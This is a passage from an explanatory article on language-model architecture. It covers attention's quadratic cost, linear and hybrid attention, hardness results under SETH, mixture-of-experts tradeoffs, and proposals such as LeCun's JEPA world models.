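Compute is a better measure than parameter count. The 1-trillion-parameter model in the forecast needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is four times that. At 20 tokens per parameter, Grok 4's compute could train a dense model with about 2 trillion parameters. Training compute has therefore reached the range Patel considered the practical limit. The forecast for dense models remains largely untested, however, because developers have had little reason to build one that large.

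### Why attention is expensive in long texts

MoE does not reduce the computation needed for attention, which compares each token with all the tokens before it. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs to compare, and a text of 10,000 has about 50 million. The number of comparisons grows quadratically, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples it.

Memory is a second problem. Each layer stores the key for every earlier token, along with a value, which holds the information that later tokens receive. As an invented example, if the keys and values took up 240 kilobytes per token across all layers, a text of a million tokens would need 240 gigabytes, the memory of three H100 chips. The model has to read all the stored keys and values to generate each new token.

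Developers use several alternatives to full attention that need less compute. Sliding-window attention uses only the most recent tokens. Sparse attention selects some of the earlier tokens and uses only those. If the selector compares each new token with every earlier one, compute still grows quadratically with sequence length, though each comparison can require much less of it.

Linear attention goes further by replacing the stored keys and values with a table of fixed size, S. In a simple version, each new token updates the table as follows:

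S_new = γ × S_old + v × kᵀ

Here k is the token's key, v is its value, and v × kᵀ is a table that links the two. γ is a number slightly below one that makes old information fade. If γ is 0.99, information keeps 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and almost none after 1,000. The model reads from the table by multiplying it by the current token's query. Newer versions let the model adjust how quickly information fades, or erase an old entry before writing a similar one.

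If each key and value is a list of 128 numbers, the table takes as much memory as the keys and values of 64 tokens. This saves a lot of memory when the text is a million tokens long, but the table cannot preserve every detail of it.

### Hybrid models

Hybrid models keep full (ordinary) attention in some layers and use a kind that takes less compute in the rest. *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026) uses three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, following Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) uses a ratio of seven to one in its Ring-flash-linear-2.0 model. The seven-to-one ratio cuts the quadratic part of the work to an eighth of what it would be with full attention in every layer, but that part still grows with the square of the text's length. The same amount of quadratic work therefore allows a text only about 2.8 times as long.

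*Every Attention Matters* found that hybrids reached a lower loss than full attention at the same training compute. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, instead found that six kinds of hybrid had almost the same loss as a full-attention model. The two results may be compatible, because Qiao and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens. If a hybrid learns as much from each token as a full-attention model but needs less computation to process it, the hybrid will reach a lower loss at equal compute without starting a new curve.

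Qiao and colleagues also tested which layers supply hybrids with information from distant text, and nearly all of it came through the full-attention layers. Predictions on long documents became much worse when those layers were limited to about 2,000 tokens. Putting the same limit on the cheaper layers made little difference, even for recurrent layers that could in principle retain information from the whole text.

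A larger sliding window even slowed the model's learning to use distant text, although the differences between window sizes shrank with more training. With a window of 2,048 tokens, the model could often predict the next token from nearby text, so its full-attention layers received a weaker training signal to look further back. The largest model in the study had only 0.48 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, so larger models may behave differently.

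A theoretical result supports this. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) studies tasks in which a model must follow a chain of steps, using each step's result to find the next. It proves that adding even an enormous number of linear-attention layers helps very little with such tasks if the model has few full-attention layers.

### What the mathematical limits rule out

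Computer scientists have tried to prove that nothing can do the work of attention much faster. Their proofs assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), an unproved but widely used conjecture about logic puzzles with yes-or-no variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2^n attempts, and SETH says that no method can do much better on the hardest puzzles. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that if SETH is true, even approximating attention takes quadratic time.

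There are exceptions, which Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, describe. If all the numbers in the queries and keys are small, a fast approximation is possible, but attention is then spread almost evenly over the text. A faster method also exists when the lists are short. For lists of d numbers and a text of n tokens, its running time grows roughly as

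n^(2 − 1/d)

With d = 2, this is a large improvement over n². With d = 128, it would save only about 10% on a text of a million tokens, and the method's overhead would probably outweigh that. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) extends the lower bounds from a single attention calculation to whole transformers without feed-forward layers.

A new architecture could avoid attention altogether, but this would not make some tasks much faster if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) proved that, under SETH, no method can always find the two most similar documents in a large collection in much less than quadratic time. A single-layer transformer can do a version of this task.

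These proofs count against proposed replacements more than against transformers, but they leave plenty of room for improvement. They concern the hardest possible inputs and very long texts, and ordinary writing may be much easier. They allow savings by a constant factor, such as the eightfold saving in a hybrid. They also don't establish how much higher the loss would be on ordinary text for a model that uses less computation, because predicting the next word seldom requires comparing every pair of documents. When a task does require this, a model whose attention uses less computation could still run a separate program to make the comparisons.

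### When a more complex model is worth it

Replacing LSTMs with transformers simplified training in one important way, because chips no longer had to process the tokens of a passage in order. Most later changes have saved computation by making the system more complicated.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) is the clearest case of an architecture change that saves compute but can lose training time to more frequent interruptions and loss spikes. The compute saving is usually much larger than the lost time. If MoE cut compute sevenfold but reduced effective training time from 97% to 90%, the net saving would still be about 6.5-fold, not counting the extra memory and engineering work.

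Hybrids reduce the memory and computation needed for long texts, but engineers need fast software for two kinds of attention and must decide which layers use each. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) addresses this choice for converting an existing transformer. A model with 32 layers that keeps full attention in eight of them has more than 10 million possible arrangements. Developers can use a regular pattern instead of searching, but it may not be the best arrangement.

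### The case for a different approach

Some prominent researchers think these changes are too small. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI (Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). In his view, an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets it predict the results of its actions. He wants systems to learn this model by watching and acting as well as reading.

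LeCun proposes JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture). A language model predicts the exact next token, and some video models predict every pixel. A JEPA system instead predicts a compressed description of what comes next. From video of a tree in the wind, it could learn that the branches will move without predicting the position of every leaf. A second system would use these predictions to plan actions and would learn from the results.

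Ilya Sutskever makes a broader claim, that the age of scaling is over. He dates that age from 2020 to 2025 and expects a return to the kind of research that came before, this time with very large computers. His view is compatible with keeping transformers, since the new ideas could be about training instead of architecture.

Their strongest argument is that people can learn from so little experience. The article's author learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 100,000 times as much practice. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a new driver has already spent years learning how objects and people move, and Waymo aims for a higher standard than a driving test. But the gap is too large for these differences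 to explain easily.

The history of architectures also supports the opposite view, that transformers are general enough and the main limits lie in data, optimization and the training system. On this view, a new architecture helps when it removes an obstacle to scaling. Attention removed the fixed-size memory, MoE reduced the computation per parameter, and hybrids reduce the computation and memory needed for long texts. An obstacle that barely affects a small model may severely limit a large one, which would explain why some important changes look minor in early tests.

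This account fits the measurements well, but it is hard to disprove, because its supporters can blame any plateau on an obstacle that nobody has found yet. It also doesn't explain why people learn from so much less experience than language models do. That difference could come from the architecture, the training method or the kind of data, and LeCun's proposal changes more than one of these. V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of JEPA for video, is built from transformers, so its success would be evidence for a new training objective rather than against the transformer.

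The results so far are promising but narrow. A robot using V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command. Other world models generate realistic images and help train self-driving cars. But planning with a world model still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, aims to build world models that predict the results of many kinds of action, including abstract ones such as entering a new market. None of the demonstrations measures how performance grows with compute on the tasks that language models do, so they don't yet show whether world models follow a better curve.
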